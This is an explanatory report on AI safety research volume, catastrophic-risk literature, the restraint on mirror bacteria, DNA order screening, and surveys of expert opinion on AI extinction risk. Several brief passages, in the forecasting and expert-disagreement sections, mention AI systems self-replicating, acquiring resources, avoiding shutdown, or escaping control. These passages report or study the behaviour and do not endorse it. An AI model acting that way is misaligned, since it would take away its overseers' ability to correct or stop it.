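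Conference counts also miss safety research in workshop papers, preprints, company reports and forum posts, where a large part of the field's work appears, according to the 2026 post. This is one reason topics like control look so small. Some work is never published. Juric and colleagues noted that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had decided, for security reasons, not to publish most of its research.

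*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a private database that gives a rough idea of how much safety research is published outside the conferences. Its author started with about 350 safety papers and collected some 8,000 others that cited at least three of them. Anthropic's model Claude then read and summarised those that were clearly about safety. The database now holds close to 4,000 papers, compared with 2,319 safety papers at the three conferences since 2020. Even the larger number is too low, because the database contains few blog posts and the choice of the first 350 papers affected which others were collected.

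The database's author doubts that most of these papers are substantive. He argues that academics advance by publishing novel work that other academics cite, which does not necessarily make a catastrophe less likely. He is a former quantitative trader who had been in the field for about a month, so his judgment of the papers' quality deserves limited weight. His point about incentives is harder to dismiss, and it applies to any attempt to measure progress by counting papers.

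### Growth outside the dedicated organisations

Most of the growth now comes from researchers with no visible connection to the organisations that specialise in AI safety. The 2026 post searched the full text of the safety papers for the names of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, then used a language model to check whether each name was an author's affiliation, an acknowledgment or only a passing mention. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had an affiliation or acknowledgment of this kind. In 2026, 150 (16%) of the 954 papers whose text could be obtained had one.

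Between the two years, papers with a link to the listed organisations rose 30-fold, while papers without one rose 200-fold, from 4 to 804. Papers without a link accounted for 800 of the total increase of 945.

Nine papers are again too few for a precise comparison. Across all years, about 600 of some 2,300 papers had a link, which implies a proportion of about a third in 2020–2025. This smaller fall, from a third to a sixth, is better supported than a fall from five in nine. The authors estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations, and counting these would raise the figure for 2026 to 17 or 18%. Including organisations that were too new or obscure for their list would raise it further.

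This finding supports the Berkeley researcher's comment that McAleese's headcount left out many academics. The number of safety papers nearly doubled each year, while the number of technical staff at known organisations probably grew by 24 to 46% a year. People outside the listed safety organisations wrote many of the additional papers.

Among the organisations on the list, the MATS fellowship led the most papers (48), followed by Mila, an AI institute in Montreal (46), and Google DeepMind (42). Mila's number is somewhat too high because the model's classifications include some papers that Mila members only co-wrote or supervised. If every paper with at least one author from an organisation is counted, the order changes, and Google DeepMind has 107 papers, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51. Open Philanthropy is the charitable funder acknowledged most often, but in only 120 papers, about 5% of all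 the safety papers. The Long-Term Future Fund comes next with 10.

In 2018 a few institutes and one large funder could have spread a new norm through much of the field, such as withholding methods that make models easier to misuse. By this measure, a norm spread through the same network would now reach about one paper in six. Many more groups can also publish such methods on their own, which worsens the unilateralist's curse. The conferences are better placed to set a norm because they decide what to accept from everyone.

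The arrival of new researchers is also weak evidence that people agree on the risk. A doctoral student may work on interpretability because she fears that humans will lose control of AI, because she finds the problem interesting, or because companies hire people with that skill.

### Companies and universities

Company researchers have more influence than you would expect from the number of papers they publish. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Using a language model, the researchers classified 1,178 of these papers (12%) as work on safety and reliability. That share is higher than at the conferences because the study excludes other kinds of AI and includes research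 on products already in use.

To avoid double counting, Strauss and colleagues divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company got credit for half the paper and half its citations. By this count, the universities published 3,578 papers on generative AI and the companies 1,527. The companies' papers received 119,845 citations (78 per paper), while the universities' received 78,858 (22 per paper). In safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations than any of the six universities.

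The companies' lead in citations is probably larger than these numbers show, because Strauss and colleagues had no citation data for an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions. That paper has about 13,000 citations, and including it would raise OpenAI's total by almost three quarters.

Companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while research on ethics and bias came mainly from universities. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with risks that arise after release, in areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Universities published 53 papers on misinformation, and companies published eight.

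Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and ideas about existential risk for directing attention to the model itself and away from its everyday use. Companies have good reason not to publish evidence that their products harm people, but the data would look much the same if they studied what they were best equipped to study. The search for neglected risks also relied on a short list of keywords, so it would have missed a paper about chatbots giving patients bad advice unless the title or abstract contained a word such as "hospital" or "clinician".

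Published research fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may be holding work back for competitive reasons. Strauss and colleagues also found surprisingly few papers co-written by the companies and universities. Both findings are discouraging for cooperation on safety, because companies that keep results to themselves leave rivals to repeat the work and give outsiders less to check. But the data end in March 2025, so they do not cover the rapid growth of safety work since then.

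### China and other countries

The most detailed figures by country come from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University. Its definition is very broad, covering most subjects people associate with AI safety or security. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimated that about 45,000 articles meeting this definition appeared between 2018 and 2023. Annual output rose 312% over those years, but safety still made up only about 2% of all AI research. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported that some people in the field dislike definitions that go so far beyond existential risk, while others welcome them.

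The table uses newer data from ETO's *AI safety*, which covers 2019 to 2024. An article with authors in two countries counts toward both. Some articles list no author affiliations, so all the shares are somewhat too low.

| Country | Articles | Share of all articles | Growth 2019–2024 | Share of most-cited articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% | 30% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% | 16% |
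| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% | 6% |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% | 2% |

China publishes the second-most articles, and its output is growing much faster than that of the United States. Carnegie Mellon University published the most articles of any institution (646), followed by Tsinghua University (588) and the Chinese Academy of Sciences (494), both ahead of MIT and Stanford. American articles still receive more citations on average (48) than Chinese ones (36).

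Successive editions of these figures don't show a reliable trend, because ETO's data or methods probably changed between them. The American share of all articles was 30% for 2018–2023 and 21% for 2019–2024. That would mean a fall from about 13,500 articles to 11,829, even though the later period drops a slow year (2018) and adds a busy one (2024). The American share of the most-cited articles has changed even more, from 58% in ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* to 44% and now 30%. China's share of all articles was 12% each time.

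China's true share is probably higher, because ETO leaves out articles published only in Chinese. But much of the research ETO counts has little to do with catastrophic risk. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a report by the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, looked only at technical work on the safety of frontier models. It found nearly 15 Chinese papers a month, or about 180 a year, whereas ETO's figures average more than 1,100 a year. The papers Concordia counted covered topics such as the misuse of AI in biology and chemistry, tests for power-seeking behaviour, and ways to make models forget dangerous knowledge.

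Eleven research groups wrote a substantial share of those papers, but McAleese's technical list a year later had only one Chinese entry. An agreement on safety research among the organisations that Western surveys usually count would leave out most researchers in China, which has the second-largest output.

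## Has work on other catastrophic risks grown, and has it led to restraint?

Research on global catastrophic risk in general has also grown, from about 10 publications in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. But the field is still small, and some of its institutions have closed or lost their main source of funding. The clearest recent case of scientists agreeing on a danger and then holding back is in biotechnology. In December 2024, researchers who had once hoped to create "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror-image molecules) publicly turned against the idea. The US government barred federal funding for it in July 2026.

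### A small literature with AI at its centre

The publication figures come from Jehn and colleagues, who in July 2024 searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, for every document containing "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk". They found 3,437 documents, but many were unrelated to the subject, because people also write about the existential risk to a patient or an industry.

The researchers sorted the documents by bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar when they cite the same works. A shared reference counts for less if many other documents also cite it. For example, a book cited by 100 documents in the collection adds 1/100 of a point to the similarity between any two of them, while a reference cited by only four adds 1/4. Software then grouped similar documents into clusters, and the researchers discarded the clusters on unrelated topics.

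This left 1,105 documents in ten clusters. One contains the field's founding texts, and six others cover AI, climate change, pandemics, governance, emerging biotechnology, and food supply after a global disaster. The remaining three cover transhumanism, risk management, and reasoning about risk.

Output grew from 10 documents to 150 in thirteen years, or about 23% a year. The starting figure is small and approximate, but even if it had been 15, growth would have been 19% a year. Output fell in 2020, although total scientific output did not. Only the pandemics cluster grew that year, and Jehn and colleagues suggest that researchers had put other work aside to study COVID-19.

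In 2023, the three leading machine-learning conferences accepted 101 AI safety papers, still fewer than the number of documents in the wider literature on catastrophic risks. In 2025 they accepted 744, whereas growth of 23% a year would have brought the wider literature to only about 230. About a quarter of that literature is on AI, which leaves roughly 110 documents in 2023 on all other catastrophic risks combined.

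A search for two phrases misses a lot of relevant work. People have studied nuclear war since 1945, but it has no cluster of its own because its specialists had their own vocabulary long before anyone spoke of existential risk. The same is probably true of ecosystem collapse. Jehn and colleagues cite a study of the United Nations digital library in which nuclear war made up 69% of mentions of existential hazards. Jehn and colleagues' figures describe the growth of one research community and are weak evidence of how much attention the world pays to each danger.

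Authors in the United States and Britain contribute about 60% of that community's publications, and many of the most prolific authors work at four institutes. A small group wrote most of the documents in two of the clusters, the founding texts and food supply. About three-quarters of all authors are men, including all ten of the most prolific.

The clusters cite some of the same works, which is modest evidence that they belong to one field. The strongest links are between the founding texts and the clusters on AI and climate change, while some other pairs barely overlap. As Jehn and colleagues acknowledge, many later papers probably cite the founding texts only for a definition, so researchers who cite the same texts may not have read each other's work.

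Jehn and colleagues recommend more conferences, especially outside Britain and the United States, and workshops that bring technical and policy researchers together. They also suggest regular assessment reports like those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarise what researchers agree on in a form governments can use. They would like a dedicated journal but concede the field may be too small for one. They also want more research on risks other than AI. The gaps Jehn describes are real, though he has an interest in this last recommendation because he works for an organisation that studies food supply after a catastrophe.

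### Closures and lost funding

One of the four institutes, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, closed in April 2024. Another, Jehn's employer, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), was cutting programmes in 2025 while appealing for $800,000. Its work on feeding people through a nuclear winter has few other supporters.

Work on nuclear risk lost much more money. The MacArthur Foundation was for years the largest private funder of nuclear weapons policy work, supplying by most estimates between a third and a half of the field's philanthropic money. In 2021 it decided to leave the field, after evaluators found no clear route to its main goal of ending the production of weapons-usable material. Other donors have replaced only part of the loss. Philanthropic spending on nuclear risk is now tens of millions of dollars a year, compared with hundreds of millions for AI safety.

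The MacArthur Foundation was winding down its nuclear grants when Russia invaded Ukraine and made nuclear war a more pressing worry. A field that depends on one or two large donors can evidently shrink while the danger it studies is growing.

### What mirror life is

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms. All known life builds its proteins from "left-handed" components and its DNA from "right-handed" ones. A mirror organism, most plausibly a bacterium, would consist entirely of the opposite forms. Evolution cannot reverse every molecule in a cell at once, so somebody would have to build it.

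A mirror bacterium should function as well on its own as the ordinary bacterium it copies, but its interactions with other living things could be dangerous. Biological molecules recognise each other largely by shape, which Field (2024), in *Scientists urge halt to research on creating synthetic “mirror” bacteria*, compares to the fit between a hand and a glove. An immune system might therefore fail to recognise a mirror bacterium, and the viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might be unable to infect or digest it. If it escaped, it could cause fatal infections in many species and persist in the environment as a source of new ones.

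Scientists have known about the danger of mirror life for decades. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) traces this awareness to 1992, when a group writing in *Science* urged anyone who hoped to synthesise life to consider the danger first. Yet as late as 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a team that aimed to design and build mirror cells, and public funders in China and Europe supported related work.

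The foundation Open Philanthropy helped to change this. In 2019 it began funding biosecurity research by Kevin Esvelt of MIT, including work on mirror life, according to Ornes in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. Accounts differ on who first raised the subject. Ornes credits someone at the foundation, while The New York Times (2024) reports that Esvelt took his concerns to the foundation.

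### The warning of December 2024

The warning, *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues), appeared in *Science* with a technical report of about 300 pages. Its 38 signatories included two Nobel laureates and specialists in immunology, ecology and synthetic biology. About two-thirds worked at American institutions. Three were based in China, and others worked in Brazil, France, Germany, India, Japan, Singapore and Britain.

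Some of the signatories had long wanted to create mirror bacteria, and most say they were sceptical of the danger at first. Their agreement is therefore better evidence of the danger than a statement from people who had always been worried. It doesn't show what biologists as a whole believe, because anyone who remained unconvinced had no reason to sign.

Adamala and colleagues want to prohibit research that aims to create mirror bacteria, unless compelling evidence emerges that the danger is not extraordinary. They also want funders to state publicly that they will not pay for such research. They would extend the restrictions to two precursors, a complete mirror genome and a complete set of mirror proteins, and they suggest considering a system to monitor purchases of some mirror-image building blocks.

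They ask for no new limits on making individual mirror molecules for other purposes. These molecules cannot reproduce, and they could make long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Most research on synthetic cells could also continue. This proposal is much more specific than the 2018 recommendations on malicious AI, since it specifies both the forbidden act and the related research that is acceptable. They do not say who should enforce the prohibition, or by when.

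The proposed ban includes bacteria designed to survive only in a laboratory. Adamala and colleagues argue that this safeguard could fail through evolution or human error, and that someone else could remove it on purpose. They also doubt that antibiotics or resistant crops would help much after an escape, because nobody could deploy them throughout the world's ecosystems.

### Doubts about the danger

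Some scientists think the warning is overstated. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, argues that the alarm is premature and that mirror bacteria would compete poorly with ordinary ones. Much of the food available to bacteria comes from other living things and would have the wrong handedness for mirror bacteria. Adamala and colleagues agree that this would be a disadvantage, but answer that many bacteria can live on simple nutrients that have no handedness, and that a lack of predators might make up for the rest of the disadvantage.

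The evidence on immunity is also incomplete. In experiments, the immune system has difficulty breaking down mirror proteins and does not reliably make antibodies against them, but nobody has tested a whole mirror bacterium, because none exists. Ireland notes that the sugar chains that help the immune system distinguish the body's own cells from foreign ones already vary in handedness between species. If so, immune systems may cope with unfamiliar forms better than the warning assumes. British government advisers have added that mirror-image structures could make it harder for a bacterium to infect ordinary cells, according to the Russian-language news report *Опасность зеркальной жизни* (kz24.news).

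Researchers could settle part of this dispute without building anything dangerous. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has listed low-risk experiments, and its biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady told Ireland that immune recognition should be studied next. The centre's computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against a mirror bacterium. This supports one part of the warning, but simulations are weaker evidence than laboratory tests.

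In June 2026, two American microbiologists, Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall, argued that making mirror organisms offers such small benefits that restraint is justified even if the danger is uncertain. Both have long defended gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a pathogen new and sometimes more dangerous properties in order to study it. They asked whether an experiment addresses a serious threat, whether suitable experts have weighed its benefits and risks, and whether its dangers can be minimised. They concluded that this work fails these criteria, and that even a remote possibility of an existential accident must be taken seriously.

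By itself, that last principle would rule out any research that someone can imagine causing a catastrophe. It is more persuasive here because stopping would sacrifice so little. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has spent years attacking gain-of-function research, quotes their conclusion in *More tedium to call out*. He and the pair are opponents in the bitter dispute over gain-of-function research, and he accuses them of inconsistency for defending other dangerous experiments, but he agrees with them about mirror life.

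There is less agreement about the tools that would bring mirror life closer. One such tool is a mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machinery cells use to make proteins. It could make mirror-image drugs easier to manufacture without using living cells, but it would also remove one of the obstacles to building a mirror bacterium. Fady would rather nobody made one. Some people in the biomedical and biotechnology industries fear that restricting such tools would stifle useful research.

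### What funders, scientists and governments have done

In February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers at a conference in Asilomar, California, signed a statement against creating mirror life unless future research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. Soon afterwards, two signatories of the *Science* warning wrote in the online magazine Think Global Health that, to the best of their team's knowledge, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. They knew of no scientist who still had the long-term goal of creating them.

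Renaissance Philanthropy, an American non-profit, explained in November 2025 why it would not fund work towards mirror organisms, and several other US funders took similar positions. UKRI, Britain's national research funder, went less far and added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails to be in place well before mirror life becomes possible.

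None of this was binding, and in February 2026 Fady was still disappointed that the major scientific bodies had not declared a moratorium. Five months later, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) went further than any of the earlier statements. It prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, and a footnote places the creation of mirror organisms in that category. Federally funded scientists who find that their work may be prohibited must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. If they don't, they can lose their grants and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years.

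The policy has less reach over privately funded research. Institutions that take federal life-science money must report prohibited work that someone else pays for, but those that take none are only encouraged to adopt similar oversight. According to the policy, stopping such research everywhere in the United States would require further legislation. The administration released the policy on 28 July (NIH, *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026) and gave federal agencies 180 days to write detailed guidance. The guidance is due in January 2027, so it is too early to judge how strictly agencies will apply the rules.

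A national funding rule also does not govern laboratories abroad. In 2026 the think tank RAND published a strategy whose first priority is engagement with other scientific powers, above all China. According to Homeland Security News Wire's summary, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, RAND expects secrecy to fail and warns that cooperating only with allies could provoke the competition it is meant to prevent. The July policy may make engagement with China harder. It permits international collaboration in general but bars federal funding for life-science research in "countries of concern", and the executive order behind it gives China as an example.

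It is difficult to confirm whether laboratories have stopped. According to the same RAND summary, some laboratories have made it their goal to build a viable mirror cell. This seems to contradict the signatories, though it may refer to goals those laboratories have since given up. No independent inspector checks, so the evidence that laboratories have held back comes mostly from the scientists who asked them to. Funders' refusals are easier to verify because grants leave public records.

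### Why restraint was easier for mirror life

Researchers have been drawn to the idea of mirror bacteria mainly by curiosity, and they can make mirror molecules for medicine by chemical synthesis, as the J. Craig Venter Institute's *Risks of mirror bacteria* points out. Giving up the goal of creating the bacteria disappointed some scientists, but no company lost an existing product. In the pace-or-race example, the reward for racing alone would be close to zero.

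Few laboratories have the skills to try to make mirror bacteria, so an agreement not to is easier to reach and monitor. None is close to succeeding. Adamala and colleagues put the capability at least a decade away and expect it to require large investments. Nobody therefore has to give up a lead, and a rival who secretly continued would need years to finish. Winning such a race would not make a country safe either, because an escaped mirror bacterium could harm the country that made it as much as any other.

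These conditions may not last. In Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, John Glass, who signed the warning, imagines a future drug company that promises to keep its mirror life safely contained. Progress on mirror molecules and synthetic cells will continue, since the warning by design does not call for limits on most of that work. As mirror cells become easier to build, more groups will be able to act alone, and the unilateralist's curse will worsen. Restraint requires the least sacrifice now, which is the best argument for writing it into law before anyone has a commercial reason to object.

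### Screening DNA orders

Restraint has been harder to achieve with synthetic DNA, which companies already sell. Laboratories routinely send a sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and ships it. Someone with bad intentions could use the same service to obtain parts of a dangerous virus. Companies that screen orders compare each sequence with a database of known pathogens and toxins, then check whether the customer has a legitimate reason for ordering anything that matches. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* recommends screening as one safeguard against mirror life too.

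Several large DNA suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed to common screening rules. The consortium estimates that its members account for about 80% of the world's capacity, but an attacker needs only one supplier outside the consortium that doesn't check orders. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it can undercut its competitors. Some laboratories now own benchtop machines that print DNA, and what they print may never pass through a supplier.

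Governments have mostly relied on guidance and purchasing rules. In April 2024 the White House published a framework that would require federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen. An executive order in May 2025, which also led to the ban on funding mirror organisms, called for a revised or new framework within 90 days, but none was issued by then. Britain issued voluntary screening guidance in October 2024.

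Screening can also fail at companies that take part. With the FBI's approval, researchers at MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. The sales were legal and the fragments were harmless on their own, but screening that fails this often offers limited protection against a determined buyer.

### The protein designers' commitments

AI has also made screening harder, because biologists now use it to design proteins that do not occur in nature, while screening software works mainly by looking for similarity to known sequences. Microsoft researchers reported in 2025 that AI-redesigned versions of toxins could get past some screening tools. They worked with suppliers on an update that caught about 97% of the versions most likely to remain harmful. The study was done entirely on computers, so it doesn't show how many of the designs would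 have worked as toxins.

Protein designers had anticipated part of this problem. In March 2024 a group of them published voluntary commitments, which more than 170 scientists have since signed. The signatories promise to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen, to evaluate the risks of their AI systems before release, and to help improve screening. The promise about suppliers is the most useful because it is specific enough to check against purchase records and it rewards companies that pay for screening.

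These commitments are narrow, however. The signatories are individuals, so the commitments do not bind their universities or employers, or other people who use a published design tool. Nobody audits the signatories' purchases or penalises a breach. The US policy of July 2026 leaves most of these gaps unfilled, because it generally does not prohibit purely computational work, even the design of new biological agents. It applies once a federally funded project plans to make a dangerous agent. For a privately funded designer, the main outside check is still the company that receives the DNA order.

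## Do experts agree more than they did on how dangerous AI is?

AI experts have not come to agree on how dangerous AI is, whereas many scientists who doubted the danger of mirror life accepted it after studying it. In the longest-running series of surveys, the median AI researcher put the chance of human extinction or something similar at 5% from 2016 to 2023, and at 10% in December 2024. Individual answers still range from almost zero to near certainty. Sceptics and worried experts who debated each other for weeks or months disagreed about as much at the end as at the start.

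### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed machine-learning researchers four times. It writes to everyone it can reach who has recently published at leading conferences and journals. It covered two of these venues at first and has covered six since 2023. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the report on the latest survey, came out in September 2026, 21 months after the researchers answered.

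The surveys ask about the worst outcomes in two ways. The older question asks respondents to imagine that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and then to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the last of which is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Since 2022 the surveys have also asked for the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

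| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Question | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | Extremely bad outcome | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | Both | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | Both | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | Extinction or disempowerment | 10% |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace and colleagues, 2017) and AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* report the early results. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 results. The Hungarian news site Portfolio summarised the latest results in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

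Researchers are more divided than the medians suggest. In each of the last three surveys, about two-fifths to half of them put the chance of disaster at 10% or more, and the rest put it lower. In 2022, 48% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, while 25% put it at zero. In 2023, the share at 10% or more was between 38% and 51%, depending on the question. Answers to the extinction question that year ranged from 0% to 100%, as Kauk (2026) notes in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. In 2024, 51% gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

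The doubling of the median in 2024 overstates the change in opinion, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers like 5% or 10%, and the median jumps when the middle respondent moves from one to the next. In 2022, the median would have doubled if just over two respondents in a hundred had said 10% instead of 5%. The mean, which moves more smoothly, rose only from 16.2% in 2023 to 18.3% in 2024.

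The mean is far above the median because a minority gave very high answers. Suppose that the 49% of respondents who answered below 10% averaged 3%, and that the 25% who answered at least 10% but less than 25% averaged 13%. The remaining 26% must then have averaged about 52% to produce the overall mean. The first two averages are guesses, but the most worried quarter is probably far above everyone else. The gap between mean and median shrank from 11 points in 2023 to 8 in 2024. This is weak evidence of convergence, because the gap would also shrink if the median jumped from one round number to the next.

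Opinion was already divided in 2016. Grace and colleagues asked about the argument that AI able to improve AI would set off an "intelligence explosion". Half the respondents thought the argument was unlikely to be broadly correct, 29% thought it was likely to be, and 21% thought the chances were about even.

Many individual researchers are also unsure. In 2023, 68% of those surveyed thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Most of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

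Researchers have moved closer together on two related matters. In 2016, 47% wanted the field to give AI safety a higher priority. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes a separate survey from 2019 in which 68% did, and in the AI Impacts survey of 2024, 72% wanted more safety research. Most of this change happened before ChatGPT. Researchers also expect very capable AI sooner. The year by which they give machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the 2024 survey.

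Experts disagreed in 2024 about how fast AI should develop. When asked which global pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower pace and 29% the current pace.

### How reliable the surveys are

Most invited researchers did not reply. In 2024, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses, and then removed people it had invited by mistake. One reader of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may never have opened the 2023 survey, and would have answered differently.

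Grace replies to this kind of criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. The survey invitation mentions only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 finished, so few people gave up when they saw questions about extinction. Her best evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, so enthusiasts for AI safety did not produce the result.

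But this comparison covers only people who responded. If researchers who would give at least 10% were one and a half times as likely to respond in 2024 as everyone else, their true share would be 41% instead of 51%, and the median would be below 10%. Other errors probably lower the reported probabilities. In 2023, researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates responded less often and gave higher probabilities. Employees of frontier developers are probably underrepresented too, since their companies publish less than they used to.

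The wording of a question can matter as much as the sample. One version of the extinction question asks only about disasters that result from people's inability to control advanced AI. These cannot be more likely than AI disasters overall, yet the median estimate in 2023 was 10% for these and 5% for all AI disasters. AI Impacts randomly assigns the versions to different people, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the difference is as large as the change between 2023 and 2024. The forecast dates are similarly inconsistent. In the latest survey, the year given for a 50% chance of machines being able to do every task was 2042, but the year for a 50% chance of every occupation being automated was 2098.

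No one has followed the same researchers since 2016. Each survey reaches a new set of authors, and AI Impacts added four conferences and journals to the pool in 2023. The field has grown so quickly that many respondents in 2024 had probably not begun publishing in 2016. A change in the median may therefore reflect who was surveyed rather than researchers changing their minds.

Estimates of the risk vary widely depending on who is surveyed. Zhang and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers a question like the older AI Impacts one in 2019 and found a median of 2%. Among 59 leaders and thinkers in existential-risk work surveyed before a summit in February 2026, the median for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%. The audience at a public event at Harvard gave about 50% before the discussion started, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public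 Event* (2026). These groups were self-selected, so growth in AI safety organisations could by itself make the average self-described expert seem more worried.

### What happens when the two sides argue

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether discussion brings people closer to agreement. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, it ran from June to October 2022 and included specialists in various catastrophic risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. Participants forecast alone and then in teams, exchanged written arguments, and could revise their forecasts.

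The AI experts and superforecasters changed their estimates little. The median AI expert ended with a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 3% chance of extinction. The superforecasters gave 2.1% for catastrophe and 0.38% for extinction, according to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*.

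Individual forecasts varied much more than these medians suggest. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* gives the distribution of about 160 forecasts of extinction from AI, expressed as annual risks. Converted back to risks by 2100, the median forecast is about 1%, and the middle 90% of the forecasts above zero range from roughly one in a million to 37%.

The tournament has weaknesses of its own. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may not have been typical. The background material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%, which may have drawn some participants towards that number. The prospect of being proved right also gave participants little incentive to be accurate. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* raises the problem that humanity's survival to 2100 would do little to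 show whether those who said 0.4% or those who said 3% were right. It would favour the lower forecast by a factor of only 1.03.

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more focused approach, which it describes in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It brought together 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 specialists worried about AI. The median sceptic gave a 0.12% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 20%. The institute asked both groups to find "cruxes", events that would become known by 2030 and would change their minds.

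The gap does not seem to come from either side misunderstanding the other. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31, and each group came to understand the other's arguments fairly well, but neither changed its views much. One of the questions participants expected to narrow the gap most was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, obtain resources and avoid being shut down. Even so, they expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap.

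The two groups were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. The question covers more than extinction, but the answers suggest that much of the dispute is about how soon AI could become powerful enough to do such harm. A sceptic who expects centuries of warning has less reason to support slowing AI down now.

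### Why experts disagree

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts to look for the causes of their disagreement. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) He asked how well they knew the main ideas in AI safety, which objections they found convincing, and how they reacted to arguments for concern.

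The experts' answers formed two clusters, with some seeing AI as a tool that people can control and others seeing it as an agent that may escape control. Those who think of a tool will worry mostly about who uses it and how, while those who think of an agent will worry about what it will try to do, even if its users mean well. Still, 78% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

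Field also found that the least worried experts tended to know the least about safety concepts. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on, that help with almost any goal. He suggests that explaining such ideas more clearly should come first.

Scepticism may also cause unfamiliarity with the arguments, because people who find a danger implausible have little reason to read about it. The Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics spent weeks on the arguments and stayed sceptical. Most were generalists, not AI researchers, so the two results can both be right, but together they suggest that education alone probably wouldn't produce agreement.

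Experts who agree that AI is dangerous may also have different dangers in mind. In the AI Impacts survey of 2024, 83% of respondents said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% said the same about powerful AI with badly chosen goals. According to Portfolio, 3% of respondents in a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers named existential risk as their main concern. That is consistent with the 10% median, since a person can believe there is a small chance of extinction and worry more about something more likely.

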